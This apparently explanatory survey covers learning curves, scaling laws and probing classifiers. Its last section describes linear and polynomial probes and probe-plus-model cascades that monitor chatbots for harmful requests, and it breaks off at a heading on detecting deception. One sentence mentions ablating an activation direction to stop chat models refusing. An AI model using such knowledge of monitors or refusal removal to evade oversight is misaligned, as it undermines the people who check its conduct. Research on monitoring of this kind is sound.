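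Kalra and colleagues also applied the measure to fine-tuning, which can make a model forget older skills. Developers often mix in some of the original training text to prevent this. The researchers computed an update from such a mixture and measured how large a step they could take before the loss on another kind of text rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the limit for general web text was about ten times smaller than for other tasks. The limits for the different tasks coincided when about 70% of the mixture was original text, which suggested that this share would allow the largest step without harming any of them.

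To check, Kalra and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures for a billion tokens each. Using little original text and a high learning rate gave the highest scores on school mathematics problems but lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice test. The best compromise was about 60% original text, close to what the curvature had suggested. The full mixture that OLMo-2's developers used contained 47% original text. The same calculation suggested about 60% for that mixture too, but Kalra and colleagues have not yet tested this prediction by training.

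## Learning curves, from 1990s learning theory to scaling laws

A learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the size of its training set. To draw one, a researcher trains the same design from scratch on, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and tests each resulting model on unseen data. This requires only the model's outputs and enough computing power to train it repeatedly, not the access to weights or gradients that a curvature measurement needs. Results vary with which examples are drawn for training, so careful researchers average over several training sets of each size.

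"Learning curve" also refers to a plot of one model's error falling during training. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call that a training curve. They trace the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions it takes to memorise lists of meaningless syllables.

### Power laws and sudden drops

Around 1990, theorists tried to derive the shape of the learning curve instead of measuring it. One theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, gives worst-case guarantees for a learner that picks the function in a class that best fits its n examples. The guarantees depend on the VC dimension d, which measures the complexity of the class. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner's error is at most d/n if the class contains the right function, and otherwise exceeds the error of the best function in the class by at most √(d/n). These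 bounds hold for every possible distribution of inputs, so a real curve can fall much faster.

Other theorists used statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, to calculate typical behaviour. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. In networks with continuous weights and smooth functions, the error eventually follows an inverse power law, but in other networks it can drop suddenly from a high value to zero.

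*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) classifies the ways generalization error can decay by the kind of machine and the kind of data. The last column of the table follows from the formulas.

| Machine and data | Error after n examples | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no noise, one correct setting of the parameters | a/n | 2 times |
| Deterministic, no noise, a whole region of correct settings | a/n² | 1.4 times |
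| Deterministic, noisy answers | a/√n | 4 times |
| Random, noisy answers | c + a/n | 2 times, for the part above c |

Shun-ichi Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) that, for two-way classification without noise, one measure of loss falls as d/n whatever the architecture, where d is now the number of parameters. Amari and Murata allowed for noise in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (1993). With noise, the loss on new data falls toward a limit H₀ as H₀ + d/(2n), while the loss on the training data rises toward the same limit as H₀ − d/(2n). With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, each loss is 0.005 from H₀.

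*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) explains the sudden drops by counting the wrong functions that still fit the examples. A function with error ε fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so if Q functions have that error, on average Q(1 − ε)ⁿ of them fit all the examples. A learner that fits its examples perfectly has at most the error of the worst function that still fits them.

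One of Haussler and colleagues' examples is a linear classifier whose weights can only be +1 or −1. With 100 weights, about 2.4 × 10²³ settings differ from the right one in 25 places, and each misclassifies a third of all inputs. After 100 examples, an average of about 600,000 of these still fit them all. Only 100 settings differ in a single place. Each misclassifies 6.4% of inputs, and after 100 examples an average of 0.14 remain. The settings closest to the right one therefore disappear before the much worse ones, and the learner never reaches a stage where only good approximations remain. After 150 examples, the average number of wrong settings that still fit is below one. They show that in large classifiers of this type the error must reach zero by 1.448 examples per weight. A less rigorous calculation from physics puts the drop to zero at 1.245.

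The learning curve depends on the rule being learned as well as on the learner. Haussler and colleagues also considered rules that output "true" when every variable on some list is true. If the right rule is "always true", each random example eliminates about half of the remaining variables, so a learner with 1,024 variables needs ten examples or a few more. If the right rule is "always false", their bound on the error of the same learner on the same inputs falls slowly, as a power law.

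### Choosing a classifier before training it in full

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used the power law to choose among classifiers at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Two of them, Solla and Denker, had also worked on Optimal Brain Damage. The group had many candidates, and training just one on the full database could take weeks. Training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best can pick the wrong one, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best classifier at 10,000 examples is no longer the best once the database holds more than 15,000.

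They assumed that for large n the test error is a + b/n^α and the training error is a − b/n^α. This is the form that Amari and Murata derived, except that the exponent α is left free. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on several medium-sized samples and record both errors each time.
2. Add the two errors, which gives 2a, and subtract them, which gives 2b/n^α.
3. Plot the logarithms of the sum and the difference against the logarithm of n. The sum should form a flat line, whose height gives the floor a. The difference should form a falling line, whose slope gives α and whose height gives b.
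4. Put the three numbers into the formula for the test error and calculate it for the full database.

Suppose the true test error is 0.10 + n^(−0.5) and the training error is 0.10 − n^(−0.5). At n = 100 the test and training errors are 0.20 and 0, and at n = 400 they are 0.15 and 0.05. The two errors add up to 0.20 at both sizes, and the floor is half of that, 0.10. The difference between them falls from 0.20 to 0.10 as the data quadruple, so the exponent α is 0.5 and the coefficient b is 1. The forecast test error for n = 10,000 is 0.11, which equals the true value.

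Cortes and her colleagues first tested the method on linear classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They predicted the errors on larger sets very well from measurements on up to 2,560 examples. They then had to decide whether to fully train a new version of LeNet, a convolutional network for reading digits. The new version had more feature maps and was clearly better after training on 12,000 examples, but training on all 60,000 would take three weeks. From three measurements, they predicted that its error at 60,000 would be less than half that of the old network. When they trained it, the result agreed well with the prediction.

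Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks, which had a higher error floor, had smaller exponents, so learning was slower. No theory at the time explained this.

Their method requires the training error to rise towards the floor as the sample grows. A network that can memorise its whole training set has zero training error at every sample size, so the sum of the training and test errors is just the test error. This keeps falling, so there is no flat line from which to estimate the floor.

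### What happens when the floor is left out

Without the training errors, the same two measurements can give a bad forecast. The test error falls from 0.20 at 100 examples to 0.15 at 400. A pure power law, a/n^α with no floor, fitted to these points multiplies the error by 0.75 each time the data quadruple. It gives an error of 0.077 at 10,000 examples and 0.030 at a million, but the true errors are 0.11 and 0.101. The fitted exponent is 0.21 instead of 0.5, because a curve that levels off looks like one that falls slowly.

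A third measurement would show the mistake, because at 1,600 examples the true error is 0.125 and the pure power law predicts 0.1125. Three points are also enough to calculate the floor. The drops of 0.05 and 0.025 shrink by half each time, so the remaining drops add up to 0.025, which puts the floor at 0.1. But a small error in the third measurement changes this estimate. A measurement of 0.123 would give a floor of 0.091, and 0.127 would give 0.107.

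Viering and Loog recommend allowing for a floor in most problems, and the power law with a floor was often the best fit in the studies they reviewed. One exception was a comparison that used decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple questions, on 121 datasets. Of the 86 curves that some formula fitted well, an exponential curve with a floor was best for 64 and the power law with a floor for 13. That comparison tested each formula only on the points used to fit it, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation. Viering and Loog advise holding back some points on the curve to test the forecast, as with any other model.

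The crossing curves that worried Cortes are also common. Claudia Perlich and colleagues compared decision trees with logistic regression on 36 datasets, and the curves crossed on 15 of them. Logistic regression, the simpler model, was better on small samples, and the trees were better on large ones.

### Translation in 2005, deep networks in 2017

In a 2005 keynote, a year after joining Google, Franz Och presented a famous learning curve for his team's translation system. The system used statistics on phrases and an n-gram language model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. Its accuracy rose with every increase in the training text, up to more than a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports that translation quality rises with the logarithm of the training data, so each doubling adds about the same number of points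 on BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with human translations.

A logarithm cannot describe the whole curve, because it grows without limit and BLEU has a maximum. Viering and Loog raise the same objection to a later claim of logarithmic growth in image recognition. Over a modest range, though, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent. If a loss falls as n^(−0.095), three successive doublings of n lower it by 6.4%, 6.0% and 5.6% of its starting value. Measurement noise could easily hide the differences between these steps.

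In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the error of deep networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition followed power laws over several orders of magnitude of training data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. The exponent depended mostly on the domain, while the architecture and optimiser mainly changed the constant in front. If that holds, the curves of two network designs on the same task are parallel on logarithmic axes, and the design that is better on a small sample stays better with more data. This would contradict the reason Cortes and her colleagues gave for their procedure.

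Viering and Loog doubt that the evidence for a power law is strong enough. Hestness and colleagues did not try other formulas or measure how well the power law fitted. They also had to tune the network's size and settings for each amount of data, because otherwise the results deviated from the power law. Their curves therefore describe a family of tuned networks, whereas the theorists of the 1990s mostly studied a fixed network.

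### Kaplan and Hoffmann

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) applied the method to transformers that predict text, and they varied model size and compute (the number of calculations in training) as well as data. Formulas that relate loss to these quantities are now called scaling laws. Kaplan's team fitted power laws without a floor, with exponents of about 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the number of training tokens and 0.050 for compute. With an exponent of 0.050, reducing the loss by 10% takes about eight times as much compute.

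Kaplan and colleagues also used the fits to recommend how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. They concluded that N should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and D as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute should make the model about 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times as much text.

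Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and recommended exponents of about 0.5 for both. With 1,000 times the compute, both the model and the text should grow by a factor of about 32. In one of their three analyses they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of weights or text removes. For a fixed budget, the best balance is the one where a 1% increase in weights and a 1% increase in text lower the loss equally, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. It follows that N should grow as compute to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann's group found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives an exponent of about 0.45.

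DeepMind tested the recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Both groups fitted curves to the losses of the same kind of model on the same kind of task, so a difference in model family cannot explain their disagreement.

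### Why the two studies differed

The exponents for the loss differ partly because only Hoffmann's formula has a floor, E. With E = 1.69, A = 406, and so much text that the last term vanishes, the formula gives a loss of 2.46 for a model of 100 million weights and 2.04 for a billion. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.08, close to Kaplan's 0.076, even though the exponent in Hoffmann's formula is 0.34. The match is partly luck, because the two groups used different texts and tokens, but it shows why exponents from formulas with and without a floor aren't comparable.

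Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) traced much of the difference between the recommendations, which the floor does not explain, to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. A transformer begins with an embedding table, which stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan's count left this table out. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a small transformer of width 256 and four layers has 12.8 million weights in the table and about 3.1 million elsewhere. At width 4,096 and 32 layers, the table holds only about 3% of the weights.

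A rough calculation shows how this omission could turn 0.5 into something like 0.73. Suppose that developers increase the number of layers in proportion to the width w, so that the table grows as w and the rest of the network as w³. Suppose also that Hoffmann is right and text should grow in proportion to all the weights. In very small models, the table dominates, so the text grows as w. Compute, counted without the table, grows as w³ × w = w⁴, so the counted weights grow as compute to the power 3/4. In large models, the table is negligible, so the text grows as w³, compute grows as w⁶, and the exponent is 1/2. Kaplan's result is close to the value for small models.

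Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected three things. They counted the compute of the last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models. They changed the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, because a fixed warm-up takes up too much of a short run. They also tuned the optimiser separately at each scale. After these corrections, their results agreed with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's group had suspected that the disagreement came from how Kaplan lowered the learning rate during training, but Porian and colleagues found that careful decay was not essential.

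Hoffmann's study also had a fitting problem. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed its data from the published plots and found that the fitted formula with the floor did not match them well. The reported uncertainty was also so small that it would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's group had probably done fewer than 500. Their refit gave α and β of about 0.35 and 0.37, which puts the exponent for N at 0.51, in line with the other two analyses. The recommendation survived because it also rested on those analyses.

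Developers do not always follow the recommendation. It minimises the compute needed for training, but a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

### Curves that rise

More data can make a model worse, even on average. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) surveyed earlier work and found that the main line of theory from the 1980s and 1990s contained only learning curves that never got worse with more data. Others had described curves where error rises, the first in 1989.

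Even linear regression can produce a peak in the learning curve. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, true weights whose squares add up to 1, and noise with a variance of 1. If several sets of weights fit the data exactly, the fitting method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is 1.5 with 50 examples and 10.1 with 90, and it falls back to 1.0 only at about 200. Near 100 examples there are about as many equations as unknowns, so fitting the noise requires extreme weights. With far fewer examples, smaller weights can fit the data, and with far more, the noise averages out. Weight decay can remove the peak.

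Language models show a related effect. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small, repeated sample. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million weights did about as well as a model half its size trained without repeated data. The damage was worst when models began to memorise the repeated text, and mostly went away with fewer or many more repeats.

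This is a serious problem for extrapolation from small runs. In a series with about 120 repeats, the loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes until the models reached 100 million weights, and then departed from it. A researcher who had stopped at 100 million would have had a good fit and an overly optimistic forecast. Hernandez and colleagues themselves extrapolated that text repeated only twice could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they add that the harm would probably be smaller in practice because developers train such models on more than 100 billion tokens.

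### Reinforcement learning and downstream ability

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, now takes up a large share of the compute for language models. Its curves show a success rate that rises to a ceiling, so a power law in the loss does not apply directly. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on such runs and fitted an S-shaped curve:

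R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness. Far beyond C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as 1/C^B, so the end of the curve follows the old power law with a floor, except that it rises toward a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues used the fits to separate design choices that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model reach it sooner, and to predict the course of a run of 100,000 processor-hours.

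Such a fit needs data from beyond the midpoint. With R₀ = 0 and B = 1, a run with a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1,000 has a success rate of 0.055 at C = 100, and a run with a ceiling of 0.9 and a midpoint of 1,500 has a rate of 0.056. At C = 10,000 their rates are 0.55 and 0.78. Because the early rates are nearly the same, a developer who compares training recipes on short runs could easily discard the one with the higher ceiling.

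Extrapolation is now routinely used to plan pre-training, the stage that teaches a model to predict text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. By comparison, Cortes and her colleagues had extrapolated LeNet's curve by a factor of five in data. Sean McLeish and colleagues (2025) published more than 4,000 saved versions of transformers with different shapes and training settings. They found, however, that the recommended balance could change a great deal depending on the experiment's design and which versions were fitted.

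Few users care about a model's loss itself; they care whether it can answer questions or write working code, which researchers call downstream ability. A smooth loss does not guarantee smooth improvement in downstream ability. If an answer needs ten tokens in a row to be right, and the model gets each right independently with probability 0.8, it succeeds 11% of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 0.95, 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models because they are measured with such all-or-nothing scores.

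One way around this is to predict the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. Meta did this for Llama 3 on a set of science questions, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude of compute, and reported that the forecast was only slightly too low. Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) found that the average error over many tasks followed the loss closely, but individual tasks were harder to predict.

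Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data to check how often this works. Only 39% of the tasks showed a predictable trend, and small changes in the setup, such as different pre-training data, could alter the trend completely. A predictable trend on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the next will have one. It may be safe to extrapolate the average but not the single ability that a developer or a safety researcher worries about.

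Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, questions a different use of the curves, which is to draw conclusions about the learner from their shape. In his model, a learner meets situations at random, and its error is the probability that the next situation is one it has not yet mastered. The same learner can have an exponential or a power-law curve, depending on how often each situation occurs. If all K situations are equally common, the chance that a given one has not come up after t trials is (1 − 1/K)^t, so the error falls exponentially. If the k-th most common situation instead has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), then after t trials the learner has met most situations with a frequency above 1/t, which are roughly the first t^(1/(1+s)). The rest have a total frequency proportional to t^(−s/(1+s)), so the error falls as a power law.

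With s = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, close to Kaplan's exponent for data. The match may well be a coincidence, because each situation in Novikov's model is either mastered or not, and learning one never helps with another. Language models do generalise from one text to another, and he acknowledges that his model leaves this out. It is harder to dismiss his narrower point that we can learn very little about how a transformer works inside from a good power-law fit to its losses, because he identifies three different mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape.

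## Probing, from recurrent networks to monitoring language models (2015 to 2026)

Probing uses a model's activations, whereas a learning curve requires only its outputs and shows little about what happens inside it. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, saves the activations from one place in it, and trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from them. If the classifier can tell singular nouns from plural ones on words it was not trained on, the activations must carry information about grammatical number.

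*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output, and fₗ(x) is its activation at layer l. The probe g predicts a property z, such as a word's part of speech, from fₗ(x).

1. Choose a trained network and a layer, and freeze the network's weights.
2. Collect inputs with known values of z, and set some of them aside for testing.
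3. Run the network on all the inputs and store the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Train the probe on the stored activations.
5. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside, and compare this with a baseline.

Most probes are linear. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes s = w₀ + w·h, where h is the activation vector, and turns s into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and w₀ = −1, the score is 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

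The accuracy in step 5 means little by itself. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8% and asks whether that is high or low. If 90% of the test nouns are singular, the probe does worse than answering "singular" every time.

### Word vectors, translation and images, 2015 and 2016

The first probes worked on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, took embeddings from six algorithms and trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, gender, case or tense from its vector, in seven languages from Basque to Swedish. He compared each result with a baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and an approximate upper bound, the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent label. Accuracy is limited because each word has only one vector, so the vector for "put" cannot show whether the word is in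 the past or present tense in a particular sentence. The better embeddings came close to the upper bound.

Mohit Bansal and colleagues had earlier sorted one kind of embedding into 1,000 clusters, assigned each cluster a part of speech, and reported an accuracy of 81.1% for embeddings trained with a wide window of context and 85.8% for a narrow one. Köhn's classifier scored 94.4% on both, so the earlier gap may have come from information lost in the clustering.

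Also in 2015, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities from word vectors. A year later, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight studied the hidden states of recurrent translation networks to find out how much grammar the networks had learned, since it was not built into them as it had been in older translation systems. They predicted properties such as the tense of an English sentence more accurately from the hidden states of a network that translated it into French or German than from those of a network that had only learned to copy English.

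Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the same idea to image networks and called the classifiers probes. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points without affecting it. In the image network ResNet-50, they trained a probe after each of the 16 residual blocks to identify the object in a photograph. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with a drop at almost every block in between.

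The probes did best on the last layers, which seems paradoxical. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the object than that layer did, and the raw pixels must contain the most. Alain and Bengio argued that a network rearranges information until a simple classifier can use it. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily that kind of probe can extract a property, not whether the property is present. Much of the later dispute about probing concerns this difference.

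### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) used probes to test hypotheses about how a network solves a problem. The networks learned to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one number, sign or bracket at a time. Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures that a network could be following.

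In the recursive strategy, the network works out each bracket separately. When a new bracket opens, it stores the result so far and the sign in front of the bracket, starts again from zero, and combines the two results when the bracket closes. In the cumulative strategy, the network keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. Besides that total, it needs to store only signs. The 3 in the example follows two minus signs, one of them outside its bracket, so the network should add it.

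| Just read | Recursive strategy: value of the current bracket | Cumulative strategy: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so they would be hard to tell apart from their outputs alone. But they require the hidden state to contain different information at intermediate steps.

Hupkes and colleagues analysed a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a hidden state of 15 numbers. It was the best of 20 GRUs they trained on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. It also did well on lengths it had not been trained on, up to nine numbers, though its errors grew with length.

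Before turning to probes, they plotted the activation of each unit while the network read an expression. The activations of two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would switch between adding and subtracting, but one of the two had hardly any effect on the network's answer. Inspecting single units gave clues but no firm conclusions, and it would miss anything that several units encode jointly.

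They therefore calculated the values that each strategy requires at every step and trained linear classifiers, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict those values from the hidden state. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one, which correspond to about 90% and 27% of the variance. Another classifier predicted from the hidden state whether the next number should be added or subtracted, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

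The cumulative strategy did not match the network perfectly. Its total changes only when a number arrives, but the predicted values drifted at every symbol, which suggests that the network took in information more gradually. The classifiers also did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))). These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because it never has to go back to an earlier sign. The network also made much larger errors on them, so whatever it did there was neither the cumulative strategy nor a good substitute for it.

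Probing can compare only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. In this experiment, the hidden state resembled one of two candidate procedures far more than the other, but a third might fit better still. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximated the cumulative strategy, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### From LSTMs to transformers

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning applied probing to BERT in 2019, with the harder target of a whole syntax tree. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the trees barks", "dog" is one link away from "barks", while "trees" is two links away even though it is right next to "barks" in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix B such that, for any two words i and j in any sentence, the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) equals the number of links between them, where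 hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for the two words. Connecting the closest words by this measure then produces a tree.

On the best layer of the larger BERT model, more than 80% of the links in these trees were correct, ignoring direction. The strongest baseline, which passed word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, reached about 60%. BERT had been trained without syntax trees, by filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence followed another.

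Other findings about syntax were specific to the network they were made in. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM language model with 1,300 units. In a sentence like "The women near John remember", such a model has to keep the subject's grammatical number in its state until the verb. The researchers removed the units one at a time and found two, one for singular and one for plural, that carried most of this information over long distances. Training the same LSTM from different random weights would probably put the information in different units. A transformer may not need such units, since an attention head at the verb can retrieve the number directly from the subject.

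The tools transferred to new models more easily. Jumelet's (2020) software library, *diagNNose*, trains diagnostic classifiers on the activations of both LSTMs and transformers. It also includes the test sentences that Lakretz's group wrote for their LSTM, and users can try them on another model by changing little more than the model's name in a settings file. Because BERT reads the words on both sides of the verb, Jumelet adapted the test by replacing the verb with a blank and comparing the probabilities of its singular and plural forms.

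On sentences with a plural subject and an intervening name, the LSTM preferred the right verb 68.9% of the time and BERT 88.4%. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller transformer, did so only 32.4% of the time. The sentences are therefore still useful for comparing models, whereas the library does not use the two units. However, a shared interface shows only that the procedure runs on both model families. It does not show that a probe's results are valid, which was already in doubt for LSTMs.

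### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The activations may represent parts of speech, or they may merely identify each word, in which case the probe could have memorised which words are nouns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) designed control tasks to distinguish the two cases. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

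Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both predicted parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. When each distinct word was instead assigned a random label, the linear probe reached about 71% and the other about 93%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was therefore 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the other. The more flexible probe would have scored almost as well on a property that the network did not encode.

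Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were more selective. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that the first layer represents grammar better, when it may simply make individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks suit properties of words, because words recur, but Belinkov points out that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Most sentences occur once, so a probe that memorised random labels for them would gain nothing on new sentences.

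Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits it takes to send someone the labels if they already have the activations. One way to calculate it is to train the probe on a small batch of labels, use it to encode the next batch, retrain it on both, and so on. A label takes almost no bits to encode if the probe predicted it confidently, and many if the probe confidently predicted a different one.

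For example, 1,000 labels with two equally common values take 1,000 bits to encode without a probe. With a probe on either of two networks, A and B, the first 100 labels take one bit each. After that, the probe on A needs 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 190. The probe on B needs 0.6 bits per label until it has seen 800 labels and 0.1 from then on, for a total of 540. The two probes end with the same performance, but the property is much easier to extract from A. The total is the area under the probe's learning curve, so Voita and Titov had in effect applied one old method, the learning curve, to another, the probe. Their measure also detected probes that could solve control tasks only by becoming complex.

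Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) disagreed that probes should be simple. They argued that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold about a property. That is correct, but it makes the result less interesting, because the raw sentence holds at least as much information as any layer computed from it. They proposed comparing the activations with a transformed version of them and measuring how much information about the property the transformation loses. Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz then showed that this criterion and Hewitt and Liang's are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. Probing can still show that a property is easy for a stated kind of probe to extract, which is a weaker claim than saying that a network "knows" grammar.

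### Decodable but unused

Even a selective probe can decode a property from the activations that the network doesn't use. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which some property, such as tense, had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. Networks evidently retain some features of their input that they don't need.

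Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the direction the probe relied on from every activation, trained a new probe on the result, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Each deletion sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, as Arditi and colleagues later did to stop chat models refusing requests. One deletion is rarely enough, because several directions can encode the same property. For example, if the first two numbers in an activation both encode whether a noun is plural, removing one leaves the other.

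Elazar's group then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words, compared with deleting the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions badly, but removing phrase boundaries had almost no effect, even though a probe had identified them well above chance. Across all the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property would hurt BERT's predictions.

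There is also evidence that probes can find properties a network uses. Charles Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to base their predictions on properties that took few bits to extract by Voita and Titov's measure. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier used a probe to edit an LSTM's hidden state, which improved its choice of verb forms. Probes therefore sometimes find what the network uses, but their accuracy does not show when. Removing a property to test whether the network uses it has the weaknesses of any ablation. If later layers can recompute the property from the remaining activations, deleting it may do little harm even though the network normally relies on it.

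### Probes as monitors

These objections matter less when a probe is used only for detection. A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, and a probe that does this reliably is useful even if the chatbot doesn't use the information the probe reads. A flexible probe is also acceptable for this purpose, provided that it classifies new requests correctly.

Linear probes are attractive for monitoring mainly because they need little extra computation. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds one multiplication per activation value, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can need almost as much computation as the chatbot. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, which is to average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of a prompt and train a linear probe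 on prompts that people or models have labelled as harmful or harmless.

A linear probe cannot detect some combinations of features. If a prompt is harmful exactly when two activation values have the same sign, no weighted sum of the values separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the sign of their product does. Oldfield and colleagues therefore add terms to the probe for products of two activation values, then of three, and so on. With 4,000 activation values, a full set of pairwise terms would need 16 million weights. They instead write the pairwise terms as Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)², where h is the activation vector, which needs about 256,000 weights with 64 vectors uᵣ.

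The terms are trained one order at a time while the earlier ones stay fixed, so the linear probe remains intact inside the larger classifier. The classifier computes the next term only if the probability so far is close to 0.5. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, it stops after the linear part for a prompt scored at 0.97 and continues for one scored at 0.6. On a benchmark with many deliberately disguised requests, in four language models with up to 30 billion parameters, stopping early performed about as well as computing every term and used only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe. The extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe, but only for some models and some categories of harm.

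Other groups use a probe as the first stage and a separate language model as the second. Alex McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that this saves a great deal of computation, because the language model, which takes more computation to run, reads only the cases where the probe's result is uncertain. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported the same that year.

### Detecting deception

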